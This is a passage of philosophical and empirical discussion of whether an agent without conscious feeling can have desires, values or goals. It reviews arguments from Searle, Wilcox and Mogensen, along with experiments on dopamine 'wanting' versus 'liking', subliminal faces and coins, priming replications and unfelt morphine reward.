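The philosopher Uriah Kriegel points out that Searle makes two claims. The first is that only a being that could have conscious states can have states that represent anything. The second is that each of these representing states must itself be potentially conscious. A rule of grammar that guides our speech but could never become conscious conflicts only with the second claim. Either claim would rule out an agent with no conscious experience, but neither requires sentience in the narrow sense, because the conscious states need not feel good or bad.

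González-Castán accepts much of Searle's picture but uses it to argue against him. If a sleeping person's belief is only brain activity, like the regulation of her heartbeat, it is hard to see why it is mental while she sleeps. Perhaps "unconscious" works like "false" in "false diamond", and an unconscious belief is not a belief. Searle answers that talk of unconscious mental states is about what the brain has the power to cause. González-Castán replies that a seed has the power to produce a tree, but nobody calls it an unconscious tree. If this is right, Mogensen stops wanting his holiday every time he thinks about something else, and most people would rather reject the argument than accept that conclusion.

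Searle also allows that repression or brain damage may keep a state from ever becoming conscious. But the more such obstacles he allows, the fewer states his principle rules out. One might say, for example, that an ant's states would also be conscious if the rest of its body didn't prevent it.

Fodor and Lepore find a related problem in the claim that each unconscious state could itself have been conscious. Becoming conscious usually changes what a state does, and what a state does helps determine which kind of state it is. Someone with a word on the tip of her tongue can often guess its first letter and number of syllables, but this state affects her speech very differently from actually remembering the word. It may therefore be a state that could not have been conscious while remaining the same state. They admit that this objection is technical. Their more basic complaint is that Searle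 never explains why consciousness in particular should turn behaviour into real representation, and argues mainly that he can't think of anything else that would.

*Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) draws instead on Ruth Millikan's theory of proper functions. For Millikan, a heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helps explain why hearts exist now. The same approach can explain what a mental state represents without mentioning consciousness. A state might be a desire for water, for example, because earlier states of that kind led animals to water and survived in the population for that reason.

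Searle could reply that this does not distinguish wanting water from wanting H₂O, since evolution could not have favoured one over the other. But a thirsty rat does not need to make that distinction to want a drink. The coarser distinctions that matter to an animal do show up in its behaviour. If someone moves a rat's food and the rat returns to the old location, ignoring the same food in plain view, that is some evidence that it represents the food by its place. Searle's third step is most convincing for creatures that can think about water in several ways, and much less convincing for ants.

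### Representation that comes from experience

Others have tried to provide the explanation that Fodor and Lepore found missing in Searle. A mental state has intentionality if it is about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* discusses whether we should understand intentionality in terms of consciousness, consciousness in terms of intentionality, or neither in terms of the other. Supporters of experience-based theories take the first option. They think that experience is about things by its own nature, and that everything else that represents, including sentences and unconscious beliefs, gets its content from experience.

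Much of the case depends on how precise our thoughts are. W. V. Quine observed in 1960 that a person's behaviour in the presence of rabbits fits both the hypothesis that she is talking about rabbits and the hypothesis that she is talking about undetached rabbit parts, since wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts. Adding what causes her words, or what her brain states are for, may not help, for the same reason. Yet she seems to know which she means. In 2002 Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued that thinking that rabbits have tails feels different from thinking that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tails. If only the feel of a thought can make its content this precise, a creature that feels nothing has no precise thoughts or desires. It also has no experience from which its other states could get their content.

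Many philosophers doubt that thoughts have a feel of their own, beyond the words and images that go with them. Animals raise another difficulty. Suppose a rat is conscious and wants a pellet. Nothing in its experience seems likely to distinguish pellets from undetached pellet parts. If wanting requires that precision, conscious rats don't want pellets either. If it doesn't, an unfeeling creature's lack of precision is no reason to deny that it wants things. Mogensen assumes, without arguing for it, that states such as beliefs and desires can occur without any connection to their owner's conscious states, which he takes to be the mainstream view.

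### Wilcox's argument that agents must be sentient

Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, argues that all agents are sentient and all sentient beings are agents. By an agent he means a being capable of intentional action, and he uses "sentience" in the narrow sense. The part of the argument that runs from agency to sentience goes as follows:

1. An agent must be able to act on motivating reasons, which consist of a desire, or something like one, together with something like a belief.
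2. Some desires are only for the sake of others. A person wants to open the fridge because he wants food.
3. A chain of such desires motivates nobody unless it ends in a final desire, which is a desire for something for its own sake.
4. Satisfying a final desire produces a pleasant feeling.
5. So every agent can have pleasant feelings and is therefore sentient.

The fourth premise comes from a family of theories on which pleasure depends on desire. In Wilcox's example, someone who wants the taste of a ripe cherry for its own sake will enjoy it, but a grower who wants the taste only to learn whether the crop is ready will get no pleasure from satisfying that desire.

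The same theories also support an argument from sentience to agency. If pleasure depends on desire, any being that feels pleasure has desires. It can combine these with belief-like representations, such as the mental maps that rats and fish seem to use, and so have reasons for what it does. Wilcox argues that it doesn't have to reflect on those reasons. A professional tennis player has no time to deliberate during a rally and may be unable to explain a shot afterwards, but we still praise it as a good decision.

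This second direction is more convincing. The cherry example shows that pleasure requires a final desire, but the fourth premise needs the converse, that satisfying a final desire is enough for pleasure. It isn't enough even in people. In 1984, Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a serious disease, wanting her to recover, and never hearing of her again. Her recovery would satisfy his desire without giving him any pleasure.

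The theories Wilcox relies on do not imply even the weaker claim he could fall back on, that an agent must be able to enjoy the satisfaction of some of its desires. On Chris Heathwood's 2007 version, a sensory pleasure is a sensation that a person wants for its own sake while having it. A being with final desires but no sensations therefore cannot have sensory pleasures, however many desires it has.

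Wilcox considers an agent without a body whose only final desire is to solve problems in mental arithmetic. He says that it would feel pleasure on solving one and would therefore be sentient, but this follows only if the agent can feel anything at all. He also accepts that people can have a desire with no feeling attached. His thesis *The Agency Account of Moral Status* (2017), an earlier version of his case, lists phenomenal consciousness among the things agency involves, which makes agents conscious by definition.

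Wilcox borrows from Mark Rowlands the example of a man with perfect blindsight, who has no visual experience but catches balls and finds his way around as well as anyone. Rowlands thinks we should count him as a visual subject, since he does everything sight is for. By the same reasoning, we should count a creature as wanting food if it does everything wanting is for, whether or not it feels hungry.

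### The last slice of pizza

The word "want" has at least two senses, and some of the disagreement comes from confusing them. Suppose you leave the last slice of pizza, although it looks delicious, because you don't want to be the person who takes it. In one sense, you did what you most wanted. In another, you wanted the pizza more, because it appealed to you and being polite was a bit of a chore.

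L. W. Sumner (1996) and Heathwood (2019) distinguish these senses as behavioural desire, which is being motivated to bring something about for whatever reason, and attitudinal desire, which is finding the prospect attractive or welcome. Your stronger behavioural desire was to leave the slice, and your stronger attitudinal desire was to eat it. Both philosophers think that only satisfying attitudinal desires can make someone better off. Mogensen gives the example of George H. W. Bush, who said of a budget compromise with the Democrats, "I didn't want to, but felt I had to." This makes no sense if he meant behavioural desire, since he did agree to the compromise.

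The functional theory is a good account of behavioural desire, and there is little reason to think that behavioural desire requires feeling. Mogensen notes that several philosophers attribute to corporations real beliefs and desires that belong to the company rather than its employees. Few people think that a company feels anything, though companies are an imperfect example of desire without experience because, as Semler says, they have conscious members. People who say that an unfeeling creature couldn't really want anything are probably thinking of attitudinal desire, and mean that nothing would appeal to it.

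Eden Lin argued in 2020 that having an attitudinal desire for something is partly a matter of feeling a certain way about it. Mogensen agrees with much of this. He thinks attitudinal desire involves a positive affective state directed at the desired thing, or a disposition to have one. Affective states include emotions, moods, pains and itches. But he denies that affective states must be conscious, and if he is right, a creature could find something attractive without feeling anything.

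### Whether an emotion can go unfelt

The older view is that emotions must be felt. William James identified emotions with feelings in 1884, and even Freud, who believed in unconscious wishes, wrote in 1915 that unconscious emotions were impossible. Many contemporary philosophers and psychologists disagree. One of Mogensen's examples is Jesse Prinz's theory, on which fear registers bodily changes such as a racing heart and thereby tracks danger. Neither function seems to need consciousness, so on this theory fear doesn't need it either.

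Mogensen knows that this will not persuade anyone who rejects the theory, so he also gives examples. In one, the driver of an out-of-control car thinks only about avoiding a crash. When the car stops, she sees how deeply her fingernails have dug into the steering wheel and realises how terrified she was. Mogensen suggests that her fear may have been unconscious, but he admits that this depends on the disputed assumption that people are conscious only of what they attend to. It seems at least as natural to say that she felt the fear without attending to it.

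*Emotions Represent Evaluative Properties Unconsciously* (Bonard, 2024) discusses a puzzle from Sarah Arnaud that involves the same ambiguity. Three plausible claims seem to conflict: emotions can be unconscious, emotions essentially have a feel, and anything with that feel is conscious. Arnaud keeps all three. In Arnaud's example, a woman called Sarah is angry with her sister and sees everything her sister does in an angry light, but hasn't noticed that she is angry. Her anger is unconscious in the sense that she is unaware of having it, though it still affects her experience. This is a sensible account of a familiar situation, but it doesn't support the case for an unfeeling agent, which requires an emotion that its owner doesn't feel rather than one she hasn't noticed.

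Psychologists commonly divide an emotion into five parts: an evaluation of the situation, preparation for action, bodily changes, outward expression and a feeling. Some theorists would still call the first four an emotion without the feeling and others would not, but that disagreement is about the word. For attitudinal desire, the important question is whether those four parts are enough for something to appeal to a creature, or only enough to make the creature pursue it. Mogensen cautiously gives "at least modest credence" to the view that emotional states don't depend on consciousness. He also relies on the experiments with hidden faces and thirsty people, but someone could object here too that the participants had feelings too slight to notice.

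### What is left of good and bad

An unfeeling creature could find things attractive only if things could be good or bad for it in some way other than how they feel. One simple view is that valence just is felt pleasantness or unpleasantness, so a creature without feeling would have no valence. Mogensen offers horror films as a counterexample. Fear is a negative emotion, but people in the cinema seem to enjoy it, so being negative may not be the same as being unpleasant. A defender of the simple view might answer that the fear is still unpleasant, and that people enjoy something else about the film.

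On Peter Carruthers's view, which Delon and colleagues cited, valence is a nonconceptual representation of value. An animal can represent water as good without having the concept of goodness, much as someone can see one stick as longer than another without having the concept of length. The representation comes in degrees and motivates the animal directly. It also lets the animal compare unlike things, such as a drink in the sun and a rest in the shade, on a single scale. Humans usually feel valence, but none of the functions Carruthers gives it obviously requires feeling.

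Bonard explains how people could represent value unconsciously. A mouse in the kitchen frightens one person and annoys another, so the sight of the mouse alone cannot determine the emotion. Psychologists therefore postulate a rapid evaluation, or appraisal, of whether the event matters to the person's goals, whether it helps or harms them, who caused it, and whether the person can cope. The first results arrive within 50 milliseconds and the rest within about 250, and nobody experiences going through a list of questions that quickly. Bonard argues that appraisals are real representations because their function is to indicate how things stand with respect to our goals, and because they can be wrong, as when someone is afraid of a harmless snake. They are also more flexible than the response of a tree that retracts its leaves from fire, because we can become afraid of a cliff, a financial crisis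 or a virus that did not exist a year ago.

Bonard calls these appraisals "unconscious" in the sense that we have no conscious access to them, and he deliberately leaves open whether there is something it is like to have them. So his argument shows that value can be represented without the person knowing it, but not that it can be represented without feeling.

Fruit flies are a useful test because, as Mogensen says, we can have only limited confidence that they are conscious. Gibson and colleagues reported in 2015 that flies moved and hopped more when a predator-like shadow passed overhead more often. The flies took tens of seconds to calm down afterwards, and the number of passes affected whether starving flies stayed at a patch of food. In another study, flies given the anti-anxiety drug diazepam became more willing to explore open spaces they usually avoid.

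Suppose that these flies feel nothing. A fair amount of what we mean by "bad" still applies to the shadow. It changes several kinds of behaviour at once, in proportion to the apparent threat, and the fly weighs it against the need for food. If the shadow came from a piece of cardboard, the fly has in some sense made a mistake. Wilcox says that a daffodil needs sunlight but that nothing matters to the daffodil itself, because it cannot be affected by anything. The fly differs from the daffodil because the threat registers in the system that controls its behaviour. But nothing hurts or frightens the fly as things hurt and frighten us, and someone who thinks that badness must be felt will say that the fly only detects threats and responds to them, as an unusually good alarm would.

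Whether that description is fair depends on how felt badness relates to representing something as bad, and Bonard lists several possibilities. One is that the feeling is the appraisal itself once we attend to it, so the unfeeling fly has the same state we have and lacks only the attention that would make it felt. Another is that the appraisal causes a separate feeling, so the fly has the cause of our fear but not the feeling, which is the part we mind.

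## Experiments on wanting and liking without awareness

If the cause of a feeling can occur without the feeling, there should be cases in which a person or an animal pursues something without feeling drawn to it. Researchers have looked for such cases in rats, thirsty students and former heroin users. Rats can't report what they feel, but the experiments on them provide good evidence that pursuing a reward and enjoying it are different processes.

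### What dopamine changes

Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, argues that reward involves at least two processes that usually occur together. "Liking" is the core reaction to something's pleasantness. "Wanting", which he also calls incentive salience, is the pull of a reward or of a cue for it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) uses the quotation marks for processes that researchers can detect from the outside and that may or may not come with conscious feelings. "Wanting" normally adds urgency to ordinary, more thoughtful desire, but one can occur without the other. Berridge thinks this happens in addiction, when a drug has a powerful pull on someone who would rather not take it.

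Researchers measure "liking" in rats by watching their faces. A rat licks its lips at sugar and gapes at something bitter, much as human babies do. They measure "wanting" by how readily the animal approaches a reward or works for it. In experiments that began in 1989, Berridge, Terry Robinson and colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' forebrains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved next to their food, but they licked their lips at sugar as much as ever. Peciña and colleagues reported in 2003 that mutant mice with too much dopamine hurried towards a sweet reward and were harder to distract on the way, but showed no more "liking" when they tasted it.

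So an animal's pursuit of a reward can rise and fall while the outward signs of enjoyment stay the same. This is evidence against the theory that animals pursue things in proportion to how much they enjoy them. But it doesn't show that the pursuit is unfelt, because a mouse with too much dopamine might feel a strong craving.

Lip-licking is also weak evidence of felt pleasure. Grill and Norgren found in 1978 that rats still do it after surgery has disconnected the brainstem from everything above it. Mason and Lavery assume that a mammal in this condition has no experience, so they would not accept any reaction it can produce as a sign of feeling. *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence* (Shevrin, Panksepp and colleagues, 2012) describes a very different view, held by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp. He thought that affects arise deep in the brainstem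 and are conscious by nature, because they supply the values that keep behaviour going and could not do so unconsciously. If he was right, these rats may feel pleasure when they taste sugar.

### A cue for salt

An animal can even "want" something it has only ever disliked. In an experiment that Mike Robinson and Berridge published in 2013, a lever slid out of the wall shortly before a squirt of very strong brine entered a rat's mouth through a tube. A different lever came before a squirt of sugar solution. The rats approached the sugar lever and kept well away from the salt lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made their bodies lose sodium, a state none of them had ever experienced. When the levers next appeared, no salt or sugar followed, but the rats went to the salt lever and sniffed and nibbled it about as eagerly as they did the sugar lever.

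*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes a related experiment in which the rats could not taste salt in their new state until after the cue test, so they had no chance to discover that they would now enjoy it. The paper also mentions earlier studies, by Fudim and by Rescorla and Freberg, in which rats short of sodium sought out a sour or bitter drink that had once contained salt, even though they had never tasted salt while they needed it.

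These rats could not have been remembering that salt felt good, because it never had. The cue presumably reminded them of the taste, and their need for sodium made them approach the cue instead of avoiding it. So an animal can "want" something that has never given it pleasure. The rats may still have felt a craving when they saw the lever.

### Feeling as the link between needs and goals

Goal-directed actions are slower to change. As Dickinson and Balleine found with pellets, a change in a rat's hunger may not affect its lever pressing until the rat has eaten the food in its new state. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes a similar experiment with thirst. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one of which earned food pellets and the other a sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. It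 would have made sense for the rats to do more of whichever action earned the solution, but they did so only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Similarly, rats that learn to press for food when they are well fed don't immediately press more when they are hungry.

Dickinson and Balleine hypothesise that a need such as thirst can act directly on reflexes and on responses to cues. Planning, however, uses the values that the animal has stored for different outcomes, and thirst cannot change those directly. It can change how good a drink feels in the mouth. The animal registers the feeling, gives the drink a higher value, and can then plan to get it. If this hypothesis is right, an animal without feelings could still react to cues but could not learn which goals to pursue when its needs changed.

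Dickinson illustrated the idea with a story about a holiday in Sicily. He ate some watermelon, drank too much wine and became ill. Later, when he was thirsty, he went looking for watermelon. He discovered that it disgusted him only when he tasted it, and after that he stopped wanting it.

Balleine, Garner and Dickinson tested something similar in 1995. They trained rats to work for two solutions, then made the rats ill after they had drunk both. The rats then tasted one solution again after receiving an anti-sickness drug, and the other without it. In a later test, with neither solution available, they worked more for the one they had tasted under the drug. This fits the idea that a rat has to feel sick at a taste before it stops pursuing it. But the drug blocks receptors that help to produce nausea, so it would also interfere with an unfelt signal that had the same effect on behaviour.

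A later experiment is harder to fit with the hypothesis. Wassum and colleagues reported in 2009 that blocking opioids in one part of a hungry rat's brain prevented sugar from becoming more palatable, judging by how the rat licked, but didn't affect how hard it later worked for sugar. When they blocked opioids in the basolateral amygdala instead, the sugar became more palatable, but the rats didn't work harder for it. If palatability reflects how good sugar feels, rats can apparently learn that sugar has become more valuable without it feeling better. Dickinson and Balleine could answer that licking is a poor guide to what a rat feels, but then it is unclear what evidence would count against their view.

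Incentive learning, as Dickinson and Balleine call this effect, could also depend on an unfelt update of stored values. *Animal emotion*, a review of definitions of emotion that could apply to humans and other animals, includes one that identifies emotion with the process by which changes in a reward's value come to control learned actions. That process does not obviously require experience. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats with plenty of sodium tasted salt, activity in their midbrain dopamine neurons fell below its usual level. When rats short of sodium tasted it, the same neurons responded more strongly than they did to sugar. A signal like this could update the value of salt whether or not the rat felt anything.

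In the salt experiments, a new need changed the rats' behaviour at once, but this need not contradict the hypothesis, because the behaviour was a Pavlovian response. The rats nibbled the lever because it signalled salt, and nibbling had never earned them any. In experiments in the late 1980s, Dickinson and Dawson found that a signal for sugar solution made newly thirsty rats press a lever more, without any further experience of the solution. But when the rats had to choose between two actions, their choice depended on whether they had drunk the solution while thirsty.

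According to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, rats short of sodium do more of the actions associated with salt, even if they have never been short of sodium before. However, Dickinson found in the 1980s that much of this effect didn't depend on which action had earned the salt. This suggests that the surroundings had become a cue for salt and made the rats more active in general. In *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, mice had to press one lever to gain access to another, which delivered sugar solution. The researchers measured presses on the first lever because actions further from the reward are less sensitive to a general change in motivation.

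So the two sets of results are compatible. A need can change how strongly a cue attracts an animal even if the animal has had no relevant feeling in the past. If animals need feeling for anything here, they need it to work out what their goals are now worth. In people, then, an effect on how strongly a reward attracts them challenges Dickinson and Balleine's view much less than an effect on what they decide to pursue.

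### Hidden faces and a fruit drink

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) tried to produce unfelt emotion in ordinary people. In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, 39 students rated their thirst and then said whether each of eight neutral faces was male or female. Just before each face, a happy, neutral or angry one appeared for 16 milliseconds. The students then rated their mood either before or after receiving a pitcher of lemon-lime drink, from which they could pour and drink as much as they liked.

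The thirstier students poured an estimated 37 ml after angry faces, 58 ml after neutral ones and 79 ml after happy ones, and drank 12, 29 and 46 ml respectively. The hidden faces made no reliable difference to students who were not thirsty. These effects are large, and the combination of thirst and type of face explained about a fifth of the variation in pouring not explained by the other factors. But the estimates come from a line fitted to only 39 people, divided among three types of face. When the students later saw faces with the opposite expression, the faces had no effect.

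Their reported mood did not change. If anything, thirsty students felt slightly worse after happy faces than after angry ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

In a second experiment, 29 students took a single sip of a drink. Thirsty students who rated the drink immediately would pay an estimated 38 cents for a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. Among students who filled in a mood questionnaire first, the faces had no effect on the price. The faces had no reliable effect on any of the 20 emotions in the questionnaire.

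Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, distinguish being unaware of what caused an affective reaction from being unaware of the reaction itself. They believe that people shown faces subliminally can be unaware of both, and they call this unconscious "liking".

The second experiment also asked the students how much more of the drink they wanted. Thirsty students wanted about half a cup after happy faces and a sip or two after angry faces. They didn't rate the drink as any more delicious, so the result fits Berridge's separation of "wanting" from "liking" quite well. The students didn't report a change in mood, but they did say that they wanted more, so this is not a case of unfelt wanting.

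The participants may also have seen more of the faces than they realised. To check, Winkielman and colleagues flashed a face and asked people to pick it from a pair. People chose correctly 51.6% of the time in the first experiment and 54% in the second, neither reliably better than guessing. However, Shevrin and colleagues point out that, in the version of the test they traced, both faces in a pair had the same expression and differed in sex or ethnicity. People might therefore have seen that a face was smiling without being able to tell which smiling face it was. When Murphy and Zajonc asked people to distinguish between expressions, under conditions that were probably at least as difficult, people did much better than chance.

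Shevrin and colleagues therefore suspect that the students faintly experienced the expressions without realising it. They compare this to hearing a remark at a party and realising only a moment later that you heard it. If they are right, the smile affected drinking through a weak feeling or perception, and the experiment doesn't show that a smile perceived unconsciously can affect it.

The same problem affects a study of pictures of food. In *Unconscious Affective Responses to Food*, Sato, Sawada and colleagues (2016) flashed a picture of food or a scrambled version for 33 milliseconds, then asked 34 people how much they liked a neutral face. On a nine-point scale, they rated faces slightly higher after food (about 4.48 on average) than after scrambled images (about 4.39). To test awareness, the researchers asked which of two similar foods, such as two pizzas, had appeared. But the effect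 depended on the difference between food and a scrambled image, which is much easier to see than the difference between two pizzas.

Shevrin and colleagues used a stricter standard in their own two experiments, flashing pleasant or unpleasant words so faintly that people could not tell whether anything had appeared. The words did not detectably affect how pleasant people's mood was. They did affect how powerful people felt, but only when the words changed from pleasant to unpleasant or the reverse. This effect was barely significant in the first experiment but appeared again in the second. The collaborators included people on both sides of the debate about unconscious affect, and the result didn't settle it. The words could have affected conscious mood by first producing an unfelt emotion, or without producing one.

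Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018), in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, repeated the drinking experiment with 50 students. Each student was shown happy and angry faces on different rounds, for either 10 milliseconds or 200, which is long enough to see them. Students drank more after happy faces, by about 0.3 standard deviations. When the faces were hidden, they drank roughly 34 grams on average after happy faces and 27 after angry ones. The effect was again clearer in thirsty students. Hidden words with positive or negative meanings tended to have the opposite effect to faces. In a further experiment with visible pictures of objects, 48 students also drank more after pleasant pictures, but thirst made no difference to the effect.

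The later study therefore supports part of the original finding, though the effect was much smaller and Winkielman worked on both studies. It gives weaker evidence that the effect is unconscious, because it tested awareness only by asking people afterwards whether they had noticed anything. Five students said they had, and the researchers replaced them, which is the practice Shanks criticised. The study also found no difference between hidden and visible faces, and Winkielman and Gogolushko admit that they would need a much larger sample to show that the faces don't change mood.

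If the effect is real, the students were unaware that the faces influenced how much they drank, and perhaps unaware of the faces themselves. They knew that they were thirsty and that there was a drink in front of them. The faces changed how much the students drank but didn't give them the goal of drinking.

### Hidden coins and a firmer grip

An experiment on money provides better evidence that people can be unaware of a cue. In *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (Pessiglione et al., 2007), 18 people lay in a brain scanner and squeezed a handgrip. Before each squeeze, a picture of a pound or a penny appeared for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds between two masking images. The harder people squeezed, the larger the share of the coin they could keep.

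Participants squeezed harder for pounds than for pennies at all three durations. At 50 and 100 milliseconds, but not at 17, pounds also produced more activity in the ventral pallidum, a region deep in the front of the brain, and more sweating, a sign of arousal.

Afterwards, the participants saw the coins again and had to name each one, saying whether they had seen it or were guessing. At the two shorter durations, they said they had seen something on only about 5% of trials. But 12 of the 18 identified the coin reliably better than chance at 50 milliseconds, so many of them probably had some awareness of it. At 17 milliseconds, no participant did reliably better than chance. When the researchers analysed only the participants and durations for which identification was at chance, the pound still produced a stronger grip and more activity in the pallidum.

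With only 30 trials for each coin and duration, the test could easily miss slight awareness. The average d′ in the cases classed as unaware was 0.19, which is not reliably above zero but not clearly zero either. Selecting those cases by their scores also raises the problem of regression to the mean. This selection problem is less of a concern at 17 milliseconds, where everyone was at chance and the researchers didn't have to exclude anyone.

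Participants knew what they were trying to do and why, because the instructions stated that "the more you squeeze the more money you win!" They were unaware only of the hidden coin, which indicated how much they could win on that trial. The coin affected how hard they worked towards a goal they already had, and the experiment was never meant to show that people can have a goal without knowing it.

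This result is still important for theories of motivation. Participants adjusted their effort to the size of a reward they couldn't name, so people don't need to be aware of a reward's size to adjust their effort to it. But the participants were awake and wanted the money, so the result provides little evidence about a creature that has never felt anything.

### Goals that people do not know they have

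Some psychologists have claimed that people can acquire a goal without being aware of it. In experiments that John Bargh and colleagues published in 2001, students did a word-search puzzle containing either neutral words or words such as "win", "succeed" and "achieve". Those given the achievement words did better on further puzzles. In another experiment, students given achievement words were more likely than those given neutral words to keep working after the experimenter told them over an intercom to stop. Bargh took this to mean that the words had activated a goal of doing well, which then operated much as a conscious goal would.

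The students could read the words perfectly well. What they supposedly didn't notice was the influence of the words on their behaviour.

In 2010, Ruud Custers and Henk Aarts summarised their theory of how this might work. They proposed that something becomes a goal when the idea of doing or having it occurs together with a positive signal. If a situation activates both, a person may start pursuing the goal without having decided to. In one of their experiments, published with Hans Marien in 2008, hidden words about physical exertion made people quicker to squeeze a handgrip when told to. If positive words accompanied the hidden ones, people also squeezed harder. This result is closer to that of the coin experiment than to evidence of people forming a new goal, because the experimenters had asked everyone to squeeze.

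Harris, Coburn and colleagues repeated the experiment on performance in 2013 and found no effect. Bargh had reported a stronger effect after a five-minute delay between the words and the test, so they added that delay in a second experiment and again found no effect. Pooled analyses of the published research, however, have found one. Weingarten and colleagues combined 133 studies in 2016 and found that incidental words changed behaviour by an average of about 0.35 standard deviations. Dai and colleagues analysed 351 studies in 2023 and found an average of 0.37, which hardly changed when they adjusted for unpublished failures. They also found that words naming a kind of behaviour had less effect when people valued that behaviour less, as would be expected if the words were activating a goal.

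Mac Giolla and colleagues, however, collected 70 close replications of individual studies in which subtle cues supposedly changed people's judgments or behaviour, and only 12 succeeded. All 12 were among the 18 replications that involved one of the original researchers. The 52 by independent teams all failed, with an average effect of 0.002.

The replications deserve more weight than the pooled results. Pooling studies makes the average more precise, but the average will still be wrong if researchers tried several analyses and published the one that worked. Statistical corrections for missing studies don't fully solve this. Independent teams that follow a plan written in advance have fewer opportunities to produce the effect by accident. The original researchers may be better at running these experiments, but that is unlikely to explain why they found a substantial effect and the replications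 found none.

Some narrower effects have held up better. In research mentioned by Winkielman and Gogolushko, Payne and colleagues flashed words about betting or passing immediately before people decided whether to bet. People were more likely to bet after the betting words. But they were already playing a gambling game in which they had to bet or pass, so the words influenced a choice they knew they were making.

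This research therefore provides no reliable evidence that an unnoticed cue can give someone a goal they didn't already have. The effects that remain seem to be small influences on how people carry out a task or which available option they pick.

### Deciding while distracted

Delon and colleagues rely on the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis for their claim that unconscious processes contribute to complex decisions. In his 2004 experiments, people read about a dozen facts on each of several apartments. Some then had three minutes to think about the apartments, while others spent that time on a distracting number task. The distracted group was better at telling the good apartments from the bad. Dijksterhuis argued that they had kept weighing the facts unconsciously, and that unconscious thought can handle more information than conscious thought.

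A pooled analysis in 2011 found that people decided slightly better when distracted, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In 2015, Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 399 people, under the conditions that supporters considered most favourable, and found no advantage. They also found that the earlier positive results came from small studies, so the evidence no longer supports the claim that distraction improves decisions.

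Even if the finding had held up, it would have been weak evidence for unconscious motivation. The people in these experiments knew they were supposed to choose an apartment, and Dijksterhuis's own group reported in 2008 that distraction helped only when people expected to have to choose later. So they had consciously accepted the goal, and only the comparison was supposedly unconscious.

Losing this evidence doesn't show that complex decisions are always conscious. People can't describe everything that goes into choosing an apartment. But Delon and colleagues need a better example.

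### Working for a dose too small to feel

The most interesting evidence about unfelt reward comes from people with long experience of drugs. In Lamb, Preston and colleagues' *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts* (1991), five volunteers who had previously injected heroin could earn an injection of morphine or a placebo by pressing a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes. They kept this up for a low dose of morphine but generally not for a placebo, although they didn't rate the effects of the two differently. Berridge describes similar findings with cocaine users, who worked for infusions and chose them over salt water even when the dose was too low for them to report any pleasure or arousal.

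The morphine result comes from only five people and needs independent confirmation. The volunteers may also have felt something too slight or too hard to describe to report on the questionnaires. This is the criterion problem again, and it is worse here because experienced heroin users might not consider a very faint effect worth mentioning.

Still, the morphine experiment is a more direct challenge than the faces or the coins to Dickinson and Balleine's view that an animal learns what a goal is worth from how the outcome feels. If the volunteers felt nothing from the morphine, they had no feeling to learn from, yet they kept working for it and not for the placebo. The unfelt effect seems to have determined which injections were worth pursuing, and not only how hard to press for them.

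Dickinson and Balleine could reply that the pressing wasn't goal-directed, and that the drug may simply have strengthened a habit. Nobody tested this by lowering the value of the morphine and seeing whether the volunteers stopped. *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers* (Heishman, Schuh and Schuster, 2000) describes a later experiment in which people could work for either morphine or money. When the researchers raised the payment to $2 for each completed set of responses, people worked less for the lowest dose they had previously worked for, but not for the highest. This looks more like weighing the options than like a fixed habit. But the lowest dose may have been large enough to feel, so the experiment can't show that people weigh unfelt rewards in the same way.

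The volunteers in the morphine study knew that pressing a lever could earn them an injection, so obtaining it was a conscious goal. They seem to have been unaware of the drug's effect and therefore of its influence on them. It is much less clear whether they were unaware of the motive itself, since Berridge's theory of addiction allows that people can feel a strong urge for an injection that brings no pleasure. To find out, researchers would have to ask people how much they want the next injection while they are still pressing for it, as well as how the last one felt.

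## Experiments on learning from reward without awareness

The volunteers who worked for tiny doses of morphine could see the lever and knew what they might get by pressing it. Other researchers have hidden the cue that indicates which action will be rewarded, to test whether people learn from it anyway. Delon and colleagues claim that basic learning can take place outside awareness but cite nothing that shows it in humans, so they need evidence that people can learn from such hidden cues.

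Psychologists call this kind of learning instrumental conditioning. Rewards and punishments teach an animal or a person what to do in each situation. The learner only needs to store a value for each act. It doesn't have to represent the outcome, as a rat must for its action to count as goal-directed. But the learned response is more than a reflex, because the right response to a new symbol is arbitrary and the learner has to find it by trial and error. This is about the simplest flexible behaviour that researchers can test using cues people aren't aware of. If people can't learn this way from cues they can't see, it is hard to believe that such cues could lead them to adopt and pursue new goals.

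### A trial with a hidden symbol

In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) reported what they believed was the first demonstration of learning from reward without awareness. Participants lay in a brain scanner while an unfamiliar symbol appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two jumbles of lines. They saw the jumbles but not the symbol. They then had three seconds to choose whether to press a button, and a picture showed them the result. For half the participants, not pressing was safe, while pressing won £1, lost £1 or did nothing, depending on the symbol. For the other half this was reversed, so that a general tendency to press could not be mistaken for learning.

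Each participant did three sessions of 120 trials, with three new symbols each time. They knew that the outcome of a gamble depended on a hidden symbol, and the experimenters encouraged them to follow their intuition. Someone who always gave the same response would have ended up with nothing. The 20 participants in the analysis won £7.50 on average, and by about halfway through a session they were choosing correctly roughly 63% of the time. Afterwards they saw the symbols without the masks and ranked them by preference. They liked the winning symbols more than the losing ones, though nobody recognised any of the symbols.

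A simpler form of the rule for valuing turns in a maze fitted their choices well. After each gamble, the symbol's value changes as follows:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (outcome − old value).

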